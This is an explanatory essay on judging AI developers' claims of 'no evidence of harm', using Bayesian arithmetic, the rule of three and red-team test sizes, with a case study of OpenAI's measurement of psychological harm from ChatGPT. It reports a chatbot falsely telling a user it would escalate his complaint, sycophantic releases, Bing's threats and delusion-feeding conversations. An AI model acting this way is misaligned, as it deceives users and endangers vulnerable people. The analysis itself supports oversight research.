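A firm's motive for not collecting safety data matters for deciding on punishment and for predicting what the firm will do next. A firm that lacked money or a way to measure the risk will probably do the study once it has them. A firm that was avoiding the answer is likely to find another reason for delay. In that case, a regulator would do better to set a deadline or send in outside testers than to offer funding.

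The certainty an investigator needs depends on the next step. A 20 percent chance of avoidance is enough to justify asking the email company for its count, because the request takes little effort and the answer is useful either way. At 56 percent, a regulator would have good grounds to demand the messages about the cancelled study. But a journalist who printed accusations at that probability would accuse an innocent company in 44 cases out of 100.

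## What "no evidence of harm" does and does not show

A developer with a gap in its safety data can truthfully say that it has no evidence of harm, whatever caused the gap. It could say the same after a good test that found nothing, or after a poor one that found nothing. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence, shows how much reassurance the statement should give in each case.

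### Clean results, missing tests and silence

Suppose 20 of every 100 products of a certain kind cause a particular harm. A test with 80 percent detection power finds the harm in 16 of those 20 and misses it in 4. If the test has a 5 percent false-alarm rate, it also wrongly reports harm in 4 of the 80 harmless products and clears the other 76. So 80 products get a clean result, and 4 of them are harmful. A clean result therefore lowers the probability of harm from 20 to 5 percent.

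A test with 10 percent detection power misses 18 of the 20 harmful products. Now 94 products get a clean result and 18 of them are harmful, so the probability falls only to about 19 percent. As a formula,

probability of harm after a clean result = h(1 − d) / [h(1 − d) + (1 − h)(1 − a)]

where h is the probability of harm beforehand, d is the detection power and a is the false-alarm rate.

| What an outsider learns | Harmful products that fit (of 20) | Harmless products that fit (of 80) | Probability of harm |
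|---|---|---|---|
| Clean result, 80% detection power | 4 | 76 | 5% |
| Clean result, 10% detection power | 18 | 76 | 19% |
| Nobody ran a test | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| The firm has published nothing | 18 | 40 | 31% |

A clean result is evidence of safety only if the test is more likely to flag a harmful product than a harmless one. If it flagged 5 percent of each, harmful and harmless products would pass equally often, and a clean result would not be evidence of safety. The evaluation group METR raised a similar concern in October 2026, when it agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Anthropic's models was low but was not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk.

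Clean results from weak tests can add up if the tests miss harms for unrelated reasons. About 29 clean results from such tests, each with a 10 percent chance of detecting a harm, would lower the probability of that harm about as much as one clean result from a test with a 95 percent chance. But tests of the same product often miss the same harms. If a chatbot does harm only over months of use, a developer could run a thousand tests on single messages and learn nothing about it.

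The last row of the table covers a firm that publishes nothing, so outsiders don't know whether it has tested its product. If we assume that firms stay silent 90 percent of the time when their product is harmful and 50 percent of the time when it is harmless, 58 of 100 firms are silent, and 18 of those 58, about 31 percent, have a harmful product.

Both silence rates are invented, and the increase depends entirely on the difference between them. If firms with harmless products also stayed silent 90 percent of the time, silence would leave the probability at 20 percent. The two rates may be nearly equal for subjects on which hardly any AI developer publishes, such as addiction to chatbots. Silence would be much stronger evidence of harm if everyone knew the firm had results, which is an assumption of the economists' unravelling argument.

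### How rare a harm a clean sample can rule out

A developer looking for harm among its users has to check enough of them. Suppose it examines 3,000 users chosen at random and finds no cases. If the harm affected a share p of all users, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This chance drops to 5 percent when p is about 0.001, so the developer can be 95 percent confident that the rate is at most about 0.1 percent.

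If a study finds no cases of harm among n people, the 95 percent upper limit on the rate of harm is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For a sample of 3,000, that limit is 0.1 percent. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, and 0.1 percent of that is 1.2 million people. Finding no cases in a sample of 3,000 is therefore consistent with any number of people harmed from zero to about 1.2 million.

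*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing the harms of medical treatments, gives the rule for samples of more than 30 and recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. All of these matter for AI:

- If the developer's check recognises only a tenth of real cases, the upper limit is ten times higher, at 1 percent or 12 million users.
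- If the developer follows people for a week, it cannot rule out a harm that takes six months to develop.
- If it samples only current users, it misses anyone who stopped using the chatbot because it had made them ill.

Small samples can be misleading. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. The rule of three is inaccurate for so few flights, but solving (1 − p)⁹ = 0.05 gives p = 0.28. The nine successful flights therefore could not rule out a failure rate of 28 percent per flight at 95 percent confidence.

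Developers can check far more than a small sample, because they hold records of nearly everyone's use. *Missing data as data* compares a city where 99 percent of residents report no burglaries with one where only 10 percent have answered. Neither result proves that there were no burglaries, but the first shows that they are rare, if the residents are truthful. If a developer checked all its users' conversations with a reasonably sensitive tool and found no cases of a harm that is visible in conversation, it would have strong evidence that the harm was rare.

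The same arithmetic applies to tests that developers run before release. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates what a developer learns if a model responds safely to all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the model fails one time in 100 and an 80 percent chance that it fails one time in 200. Safe responses to all 520 prompts lower the probability of the higher rate from 20 percent to about 2 percent. If the two rates are instead one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, the same result lowers it only to about 16 percent.

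The rarer the failure, the more prompts a developer needs. Cutting the odds that the higher rate is the true one to a tenth of what they were takes 458 prompts in the first case, about 4,600 in the second, and about 4.6 million for a failure that happens once in a million attempts. Kaur concludes that current public test sets are large enough for common failures but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

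Improving the test method can take much less effort than running more prompts. In one of Kaur's invented examples, skilled testers break 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones. If they can't break a particular model, that result is as strong a sign of safety as roughly 4,400 prompts without a failure, assuming unsafe models fail on one prompt in 1,000 and safe models on one in 2,000. But if the testers could also break 90 percent of safe models, the same result would not help distinguish safe models from unsafe ones. Readers therefore need a developer to report how often its testers break safe models as well as unsafe ones.

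### How true results can mislead

Firms can also mislead the public by choosing which tests to run. Suppose firms with harmful products choose the test that detects 10 percent of harmful products, and firms with harmless products choose the one that detects 80 percent. Then 18 harmful and 76 harmless products pass, and all 94 firms can truthfully say their product passed a safety test. A reader who assumed everyone had used the better test would put the probability that a passing product is harmful at 5 percent, when it is 19 percent.

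A company can get a similar result by choosing which researchers to fund. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, call this industrial selection and illustrate it with drugs for irregular heartbeats. Many doctors prescribed these drugs because they believed steadier heartbeats would prevent heart attacks. In 1989 a large randomised trial reported that the drugs greatly increased patients' risk of dying. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens or even hundreds of thousands of people.

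Researchers had disagreed from the start about how to test the drugs. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard wanted to know whether patients lived longer, which took years to establish. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the heartbeat became steadier, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look good. Drug companies funded Morganroth and Winkle. When Winkle noticed potentially deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled the contracts. Morganroth had held the same views before the companies funded him, so the money had not changed his mind. But it helped researchers like him publish more and gain influence, and their quick method became the standard.

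Holman and Bruner then simulated a community of 20 researchers comparing a drug with no treatment. Patients do well 50 percent of the time without the drug and 45 percent with it. The researchers' methods differ, and some make the drug look better than it is. Each researcher tests whichever option seems better, shares the results with colleagues and updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule. The company pays for extra trials by anyone whose method favours the drug by more than a set margin. Newcomers replace researchers who leave, and are most likely to learn their methods from whoever runs the most trials.

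The more money the company gave, the less often the community reached the right answer, even though the funding never affected how any researcher weighed the evidence. Public funding made this worse when it went to the most productive researchers, because the company's money had helped them become productive. Public funding helped when the funder ignored trials the company had paid for. If all the researchers used equally unbiased methods, company funding did not make the community less accurate, because the company had nobody to favour.

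Technology companies have plenty of opportunity for this kind of selection. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, cites a study of a handful of prestigious universities in which 88 percent of AI faculty had at some point worked for large technology companies or received their funding. That does not show that the companies chose people for their methods, but the choice of method matters in this field too. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a study by Twitter, now X, which found that users' fact-checking notes reduced engagement with misleading posts. The study measured engagement only after a note had appeared, when most of the sharing had already happened.

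A company can also mislead people without funding any research. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, simulate scientists testing a new treatment that works slightly more often than the old one, which works half the time. Policymakers initially doubt the new treatment and update their beliefs on results from some of the scientists. A propagandist also sends them real results from the same scientists, but only those that happen to favour the old treatment. In many simulations, the scientists become more than 99 percent sure that the new treatment is better, while the policymakers become nearly certain that it isn't.

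This works because small studies often give the wrong result by chance. If the new treatment succeeds 55 percent of the time, it will succeed less than half the time in about 26 percent of studies with ten patients, but in fewer than one in a thousand studies with 1,000 patients. Weatherall and colleagues also consider a company that runs its own honest trials and publishes only the ones it likes. With 1,000 patients in one study, it would almost certainly have nothing to publish. If it split them into 1,000 studies of one patient each, it could publish about 450 failures and hide the successes.

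In the simulations, adding more scientists did not generally protect policymakers from selective sharing if policymakers still listened to the same number of them, because the propagandist had more misleading results to choose from. Larger studies helped, and so did consulting more of the scientists. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) reports that in US federal consultations on AI, commenters from universities, government and civil society cite more research than other commenters. An agency that hears mostly from companies may therefore see less research. Journalists can also mislead policymakers unintentionally. In the simulations, reporting one result for each side never made policymakers' beliefs more accurate than reporting two results at random, and often made them less accurate.

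These simulations show what could happen, and Weatherall and colleagues rely on historical research to argue that it did happen with tobacco. The simulated policymakers take every result at face value, whereas a real regulator can ask a company how many studies it ran. The simulations do not cover non-collection, which is harder to defend against because consulting more scientists does not help if none of them has studied the harm.

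### How much evidence should a government wait for?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Rules based on thin evidence may be useless or harmful, but waiting for better evidence may leave people unprotected.

Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that "highly committal" policies need strong evidence of the risks they address, because a law based on a poor understanding of a risk may do more harm than good. They wrote during the debate over SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of very large models, which the governor vetoed days later. They also want researchers to measure how much risk AI adds beyond that of existing technology. If a chatbot tells people only what a search engine already would, restricting the chatbot may protect nobody.

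Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding too much evidence can prevent anyone from getting it. Outsiders need access to a developer's models and records to show that a risk is real, but a government that waits for proof of the risk will not require that access. The US rules for ordering tests of chemicals had a similar flaw.

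They also argue that the available evidence is skewed towards harms that are easy to measure. A developer can easily see whether a model insults an ethnic group and train it not to. It is harder to notice that the model still describes members of that group in subtly different terms. A government that acts only on existing evidence will tend to address the insults and neglect the subtler bias.

One solution is to separate rules about what developers may do with AI from procedural rules, such as requirements to assess risks and report incidents. Limited evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to introduce reporting and assessment rules sooner, because they produce the missing evidence.

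The two sides agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. Bommasani and colleagues also supported transparency, monitoring after release and harm reporting, though they wanted more research on which companies and models the rules should cover. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) treated gaps in evidence as a reason for transparency, access for outside testers and incident reporting. That is close to Casper's position, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about timing and detail.

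Casper and colleagues also complain that the 2024 statement did not disclose the commercial affiliations of five of its 17 authors. A later version said that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but did not name them. The complaint is fair, since readers of a political statement should know who might profit from it. But the affiliations do not make the argument wrong, and the other authors included Alondra Nelson, a critic of AI companies.

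Casper and colleagues say that process rules often have little downside, and that the burden of making a few companies register models unnecessarily would be almost nothing compared with the risks. That may be true of registration, but a duty to publish results can discourage testing, so some process rules could reduce the evidence unless they also required tests. Casper and colleagues answer the fear that disclosure will lead to tougher laws by saying that lawmakers would then be acting on evidence. That is a good reason for the public to support disclosure, but it would not persuade a reluctant company to test.

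Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, proposes checking whether a call for more evidence is sincere by asking what evidence would be enough. It recommends if-then commitments, which set out in advance what will happen if a model turns out to have a dangerous ability. For example, if a model could replace an expert adviser on biological weapons, its developer might have to show before release that determined users could not get that help from it. People who disagree about whether the ability will ever appear can still agree on what to do if it does. But the condition will never be met if nobody tests for the ability, or if the test is too weak to detect it. A commitment should therefore also specify who will run the test, by what date and with what detection power.

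Some risks may never meet a demanding standard of evidence. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of abilities and tendencies that could leave developers unable to predict or steer an AI system. They rated the case for loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the event. The rating was low mainly because the tests were artificial, not because they found nothing. Responsible researchers may be unable to run realistic tests of the most dangerous abilities.

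### Could anything clear a developer?

Developers can object that their critics have made suspicion impossible to refute. If critics treat a bad result as proof of harm, a clean result as proof of a weak test, and a missing result as proof of avoidance, nothing a developer does could count in its favour. The same objection applies to the conclusion that a test found no danger because the test was limited, rather than because there was none.

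Bayes' rule forbids this kind of reasoning. In the example where silence raises the probability of harm to 31 percent, 42 of the 100 firms publish something. Only 2 of those 42 have harmful products, so the probability of harm for a firm that publishes is about 5 percent. Averaged over all 100 firms, the two figures come to

0.58 × 31 + 0.42 × 5 ≈ 20

which is the probability before anyone knew whether the firm would publish. This always holds. If silence makes a critic more suspicious, publication has to make the same critic less suspicious. A critic who would have become more suspicious either way is not responding to the evidence.

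A critic can answer the objection by saying in advance what evidence would clear the developer of a specific charge. Suppose the charge is that a chatbot encourages dangerous dieting. The critic could agree to accept a check of 30,000 randomly chosen teenage users over six months, provided it would detect at least 80 percent of cases. If the check found no cases, the rule of three would exclude a rate above 3 / (30,000 × 0.8), or about one in 8,000. The critic would then have to drop the charge or give a new reason for it.

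The two sides also need a way to measure detection power, or they will argue about it after they see the results. An independent expert could write 200 conversations that contain the harm and mix them with ordinary ones. If the developer's check flags 160 of the 200, its detection power is about 80 percent for conversations like those. Real cases may be less obvious than invented ones, so the check could detect a smaller share of them.

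Critics should keep a record of their mistakes too. If an investigator suspected avoidance in 50 gaps and 40 turned out to have innocent causes, the odds of avoidance in the next gap should start at about 1 to 4. An investigator who never finds an innocent gap is probably not checking properly. Uuk and colleagues show that a method designed to look for danger can also produce evidence against it. They judged it "weakly implausible" that models released by mid-2025 had situational awareness, which includes a model's knowledge of itself, and the best study they found on the question supported that judgment.

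A developer that claims to have no evidence of harm should be able to say what test it ran, how likely the test was to find the harm, and what result would have changed its conclusion. If it cannot, the claim gives outsiders no reason to lower their estimate of the risk.

For some harms, no affordable test is likely to detect the harm even if it exists. Testing therefore cannot show that a product is safe from them, and it is unfair for critics to treat the lack of a result as a sign that the developer avoided looking. The probability of harm stays where it was, at 20 percent in the example, and a government has to decide whether that is low enough to allow the product.

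## Worked case: do chatbot developers measure psychological harm?

Chatbot developers hold the conversations in which much of the psychological harm from chatbots shows, which gives them better evidence of harm than most manufacturers have. An affordable test may therefore be able to detect this harm, even though it can be slow to appear and hard to trace.

OpenAI's record is the best documented, because The New York Times interviewed more than 40 of its current and former employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously for fear of losing their jobs. The resulting article, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), and OpenAI's publications are enough to fill in a short expected-evidence list. The starting dates are a matter of judgment, and another investigator might move them by a year or two.

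| Expected evidence | Reasonable to expect from | When it appeared at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Test of replies about suicide and eating disorders | 2020, when a researcher tried it | Suicide tests existed by 2025; eating disorder tests not found |
| Test for sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) | 2022, when Anthropic had one | After April 2025 |
| Study of how ChatGPT affects users' wellbeing | 2023, when ChatGPT had a mass audience | Autumn 2024 |
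| Search of conversations for signs of distress | 2023, for the same reason | Between spring and October 2025 |
| Follow-up of heavy users' health over several months | March 2025, when a study linked heavy use to worse outcomes | Not found |

### Early warnings from Replika and Bing

In 2020, two years before ChatGPT, OpenAI sold other companies access to its language model. One customer was Replika, an app for creating AI friends, and many of its users fell in love with them. The app grew rapidly during the pandemic, and OpenAI's safety and policy researchers examined it more closely. Steven Adler, then one of those researchers, recalled users writing in forums that they needed their companions "for managing depression, anxiety, suicidal tendencies". Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, tested how the model responded to questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts,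 and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance.

Staff debated in memos and on Slack whether to let Replika use the model. Krueger and some others thought it was risky, while their opponents thought adults should be free to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually parted ways, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for "adult content". The ban addressed sexual content, but people can become dependent on a chatbot without such content.

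Krueger told the Times that some of the later harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Hindsight may have influenced that judgment, and Replika offered companionship whereas ChatGPT began as a general assistant. But given the 2020 debate, OpenAI would struggle to argue that nobody had thought of the danger. Krueger's test also shows that a first check did not need a large research programme.

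Another warning came in 2023, when Microsoft built OpenAI's technology into its search engine, Bing. In long conversations, the chatbot made threats and told a Times columnist that it loved him. OpenAI staff then discussed how such models might manipulate people. The episode was also a good reason to test long conversations, because the chatbot's strangest behaviour appeared there.

### The first study of users' emotions

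OpenAI first studied ChatGPT's effect on emotional wellbeing after it introduced a more humanlike voice in May 2024. Outside testers had thanked the voice version more often than the text version, and some told it "I'll miss you" when testing ended. That autumn, safety researchers at OpenAI and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and recruited 981 people to use the chatbot daily for a month.

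The voice made no difference. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes, and their conversations had more emotional content. The researchers randomly assigned people to voice or text, but participants chose how long to talk. Lonely people may talk more, so the result does not show that heavy use caused the problems.

The study was also too small to detect rare, severe harm. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07 percent of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. At that rate, a group of 981 people would include 0.7 such users on average, and about half of such groups would include none. The study was better suited to measuring common problems such as loneliness.

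To its credit, OpenAI published the results with MIT in March 2025, even though they were unwelcome to a company that wanted people to use its product more. But according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, its safety researchers considered encouraging people to take a break during very long sessions and were unsure how hard to press the product team. Three employees said that some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. The idea lapsed for months, until reports emerged of severe effects on some users.

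The colleagues' objection to the evidence was reasonable, but a reminder to take a break is easy to add and unlikely to hurt anyone, so it hardly needs strong proof. Their objection was also a reason to run a larger study. Nobody has reported that a manager refused a proposal for one.

### An update without a sycophancy test

OpenAI had been measuring ChatGPT's popularity for much longer. In early 2023 it hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used the chatbot each hour, day, week and month. By April 2025 the share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

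That month OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, the model most users got by default. Engineers made many versions and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, giving different versions to different groups of users and comparing their responses. Users preferred a version that staff called HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

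The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone disagreed. It thought HH praised users too much and did too much to keep conversations going, and it set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI released HH anyway on 25 April. Users complained at once about the flattery, and within two days the company decided to withdraw HH. Staff concluded that they had given too much weight to conversations users liked when training it.

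OpenAI was still developing a test for sycophancy. A researcher had identified the risk in 2021, Anthropic had developed a test in 2022, and OpenAI had recently listed sycophancy as behaviour to avoid. Without a finished test, the tone team had only its own impression to offer in the argument over the release, while supporters of HH could cite the number of people who came back.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI returned users to the previous version, from late March, which staff called GG. The company kept GG because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. But Sam Altman, the chief executive, had publicly described the last couple of updates, which included GG, as too sycophantic. When OpenAI restored GG, it still had no finished way of measuring how sycophantic a model was.

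### Conversations that nobody searched

In March 2025 Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into them. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said the emails drew attention to "new behaviour we hadn't seen before".

The company could not tell how common such conversations were because its investigators did not yet search for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. They searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law required, child exploitation material. Journalists at the Times did some of the counting instead and found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died.

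One of the best-known deaths is that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. Ars Technica's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"* reports an allegation in his parents' lawsuit that OpenAI's system flagged 377 messages in his chats as self-harm content without intervening. The allegation is compatible with the Times's finding, because software can score every message automatically without anyone at the company counting the scores or reading the worst conversations. If the allegation is correct, OpenAI had the data about Raine and failed to analyse it.

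Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, spent about three weeks in May 2025 believing he had made a world-changing mathematical discovery. According to Fortune, Brooks had no history of mental illness and escaped the delusion with help from Google's Gemini chatbot. Adler, a researcher who had left OpenAI by then, read Brooks's entire exchange with ChatGPT, which was more than a million words long. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. According to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*, it is unclear whether OpenAI was running such tools on conversations at the time.

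Brooks also tried to report the problem through the chatbot. ChatGPT falsely replied that it would escalate the conversation to OpenAI for review. A user who believed this would have had little reason to complain again through a channel that worked, so OpenAI might never receive a complaint it needed.

*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) used leaked documents to show that people were reading users' prompts, some of them sensitive and personal, to improve OpenAI's models. OpenAI could reasonably object that searching private conversations for distress is intrusive, but this practice weakens any privacy objection to counting signs of distress now. The report dates from September 2026, so it does not establish what happened in spring 2025.

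### What OpenAI's estimates count

By October 2025 OpenAI was searching for these conversations and had published estimates of how common they were. The percentages below come from its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The last column applies them to the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at about that time.

| What the conversations showed | Share of users in a given week | Number of users |
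|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some users appear in more than one row, so adding the rows would count them more than once. The share of users with at least one of these signs could be from 0.15 to 0.37 percent.

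The estimates are based on what people wrote and don't measure ChatGPT's effect on them. The 0.07 percent would include someone whose mania began before they ever used a chatbot, but not someone who lost their savings because ChatGPT praised a hopeless business plan, unless they also showed symptoms. The Observer's *AI Psychosis* (2026) says in its introduction that chatbot dependence reportedly affects hundreds of thousands of people a week, "leading to depression, breakdown and even death". Estimates of signs in conversations, such as OpenAI's, cannot support a claim about cause.

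OpenAI's estimates may also miss cases. The company began with psychosis and mania, which it treated as more severe than isolated delusions, so a person with one false but consuming belief may not count. The estimates also leave out eating disorders, although Krueger found worrying answers about them in 2020.

A weekly figure also doesn't show how many people are affected over a longer period. The yearly figure would be 0.07 percent if the same people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, and about 3.6 percent (52 × 0.07) if they were different people each week. OpenAI could narrow that range by counting how many of the users it flagged one week had also been flagged in earlier weeks.

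OpenAI also estimated that an October 2025 update to GPT-5 cut undesirable responses in real conversations about mental health by 65 percent, but it did not say how common they had been before the update. A cut of that size would leave 7 percent of responses undesirable if the earlier rate was 20 percent, or 21 percent if it was 60 percent.

The updated model met OpenAI's standard in 92 percent of a new set of deliberately difficult mental health conversations, compared with 27 percent for the version of GPT-5 released in August. Neither figure measures performance in ordinary use, and clinicians who rated responses agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time. But the improvement took less than two months, which suggests that OpenAI could both test for the problem and partly fix it once it treated the problem as urgent.

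### Why most alarms can be false

OpenAI warns that small differences in how it measures rare signs can greatly change its results. To see why, suppose a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into categories, recognises 90 percent of users who show signs of psychosis or mania (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 99.9 percent of everyone else (its specificity).

Among one million users, 0.07 percent, or 700, show signs. The classifier flags 630 of them and misses 70. It also wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the other 999,300 users, which is about 999 people. Of the 1,629 alarms, only 630 are right, or about 39 percent. As a formula,

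share of alarms that are right = h × s / [h × s + (1 − h) × (1 − k)]

where h is the share of users with signs, s is the sensitivity and k is the specificity. At 99 percent specificity, only about 6 percent of alarms would be right. At 99.99 percent, 86 percent would be.

These accuracy figures are invented, and OpenAI did not publish its own, although it acknowledged that it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases. False alarms do not necessarily spoil an estimate, because a company that knows its error rates can correct for them:

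true share = (share flagged + k − 1) / (s + k − 1)

In the example, the classifier flags 0.163 percent of users, and the formula corrects this to 0.07 percent. But if the specificity were 99.95 percent, the same number of flags would mean a true share of about 0.126 percent. If it were 99.84 percent, almost every flag would be false. Anyone using OpenAI's estimates therefore needs to know how OpenAI measured its classifier's errors and whether it corrected for them.

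Clinicians can find the false alarms by reading a sample of flagged conversations. Missed cases are much harder to find because, in the example, only about one in 14,000 unflagged users is a missed case. Clinicians would have to read the conversations of tens of thousands of users to find a few. Planting invented cases among the unflagged conversations would take less work.

A company cannot simply have someone read every alarm. With 800 million users, this classifier would produce about 1.3 million alarms a week. If each took five minutes to check, the company would need roughly 2,700 full-time readers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" at OpenAI that could not keep up with the disturbing content among millions of messages. A team like that might help some individuals, but to learn how common a harm is, a company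 would do better to have clinicians study a random sample.

### How to find out whether the chatbot is the cause

OpenAI can already investigate whether a version of its chatbot causes distress, because an A/B test is an experiment if the company assigns users to the groups at random. When it compared HH with other versions, it measured which one people preferred and came back to. It could also have run a distress classifier on each group's conversations.

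Suppose a new version raised the share of users with signs of psychosis or mania from 0.07 to 0.10 percent. With the classifier above, the company would need about 380,000 users in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise. False alarms would be about equally common in both groups, so they would not create a difference unless the new version changed how people wrote. The experiment would be large, but it would include only about 0.1 percent of the product's 800 million users. It would not expose anyone to additional risk if the company was going to run the A/B test anyway.

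A test that lasts a few days would still miss harm that develops slowly. To catch it, the company could keep a random group on the older version for several months and ask volunteers from both groups about their sleep, relationships and mental health. That would measure outcomes in people's lives, which a search of conversations cannot do. Some people would decline or drop out, and those in the worst condition might be the hardest to reach, so the company would have to report how many people were missing from the results.

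### What OpenAI has added since

In October 2025 OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future models. It already had what it called longstanding tests for suicide and self-harm. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that when the company launched GPT-5, it said it was still working on better benchmarks for distress. OpenAI therefore released that model, too, before the tests were ready, but this time it disclosed that they were unfinished.

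Long conversations remain difficult to make safe. After Raine's parents sued in August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in them. It later estimated that its latest models were more than 95 percent reliable on a difficult set of long conversations it had built. That October, the campaign group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University tested GPT-5 and found it better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems, but unable to pick up harmful patterns over a longer conversation. The results may differ because OpenAI's tests of long conversations dealt with self-harm and suicide, while the outside team looked at mental health more broadly.

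OpenAI has since worked on recognising danger that becomes clear only over time. In a later post, it says that this work covers self-harm and harm to others, and that it may extend similar methods to biology and cybersecurity. Those plans leave out delusions and dependence, the harms most likely to develop gradually.

OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (July 2026) reported that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT used it in a given week for learning, information, skill-building or productivity. This is a generous measure of benefit, because it would count a teenager who looked up one fact and then spent hours discussing suicide. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (August 2026) said the company places users in a separate version if they state that they are 13 to 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. The company should therefore be able to estimate signs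 of distress separately for teenagers, although some of the ages may be wrong.

Outside tests suggest OpenAI should also check whether the protections work. In October 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) described tests by Common Sense Media in which the safeguards did not work as advertised. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) reported that alerts meant for parents had failed, and that OpenAI had released its first report on teenagers' use. Testers posing as teenagers can show that an alert fails, but only OpenAI can say how often alerts have failed for real families, and only if it keeps track.

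OpenAI also publishes figures that are easy to mistake for measures of harm. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that OpenAI referred more than 200 cases to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, with no breakdown. That number could rise because danger increased, detection improved or the company lowered its threshold for calling the police. The yearly count of crisis referrals under California's SB 243 is ambiguous in a similar way.

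### What the other developers measure

Anthropic has published the closest equivalent to OpenAI's estimates, the study of Claude by Sharma and colleagues. It found severe potential to distort users' beliefs in 0.076 percent of conversations. OpenAI's 0.07 percent is a share of users, so the two figures are not directly comparable. If every Claude user had 20 conversations a week and the troubling ones fell at random, about 1.5 percent of users would have at least one. If the same few people had all of them, the share could be as low as 0.076 percent. The studies also looked for different things. A conversation can have the potential to distort someone's beliefs without showing any sign of psychosis.

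| Developer | What it has measured | In whom | How often | Does it track outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signs of psychosis, mania, suicidal intent and attachment; the model's responses | ChatGPT users; test conversations | Estimates in October 2025; tests for new models | For one month, in 981 volunteers |
| Anthropic | Potential to distort beliefs, values or actions; sycophancy | Claude conversations; test conversations | One week in December 2025; sycophancy test since 2022 | No, it studied single conversations |
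| Google, Meta, xAI, Character.AI | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |

The four companies in the last row may have unpublished figures, and there are reasons to expect evidence from each of them. Meta has long studied how its social media products affect users, and Google almost certainly has the staff and computing power for such studies. Character.AI offers chatbots as companions, so emotional attachment is part of how people use its product. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that sues technology companies, says it helped file the first lawsuits of this kind, over a Character.AI chatbot.

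xAI's founder, Elon Musk, has made a claim that would need such evidence. According to OECD's *Elon Musk Accuses OpenAI's ChatGPT of Causing User Harm Amid Legal Disputes* (2026), Musk cited lawsuits over suicides linked to ChatGPT in a legal deposition and said that xAI's chatbot, Grok, had a safer record. But a less popular chatbot will attract fewer lawsuits even if it is just as dangerous. In November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful death suits. An equally dangerous chatbot with a tenth as many users would face half a suit on average, and would have about a 61 percent chance of facing none. The Observer describes a British sign-maker who became convinced in spring 2025 that Grok was alive, so the problem is not confined to ChatGPT.

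The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has asked for much of the missing information. In September 2025 it sent orders about companion chatbots to Alphabet (Google's parent company), Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, but not to Anthropic. It asked how the companies measure, test and monitor negative effects, particularly on children, before and after release.

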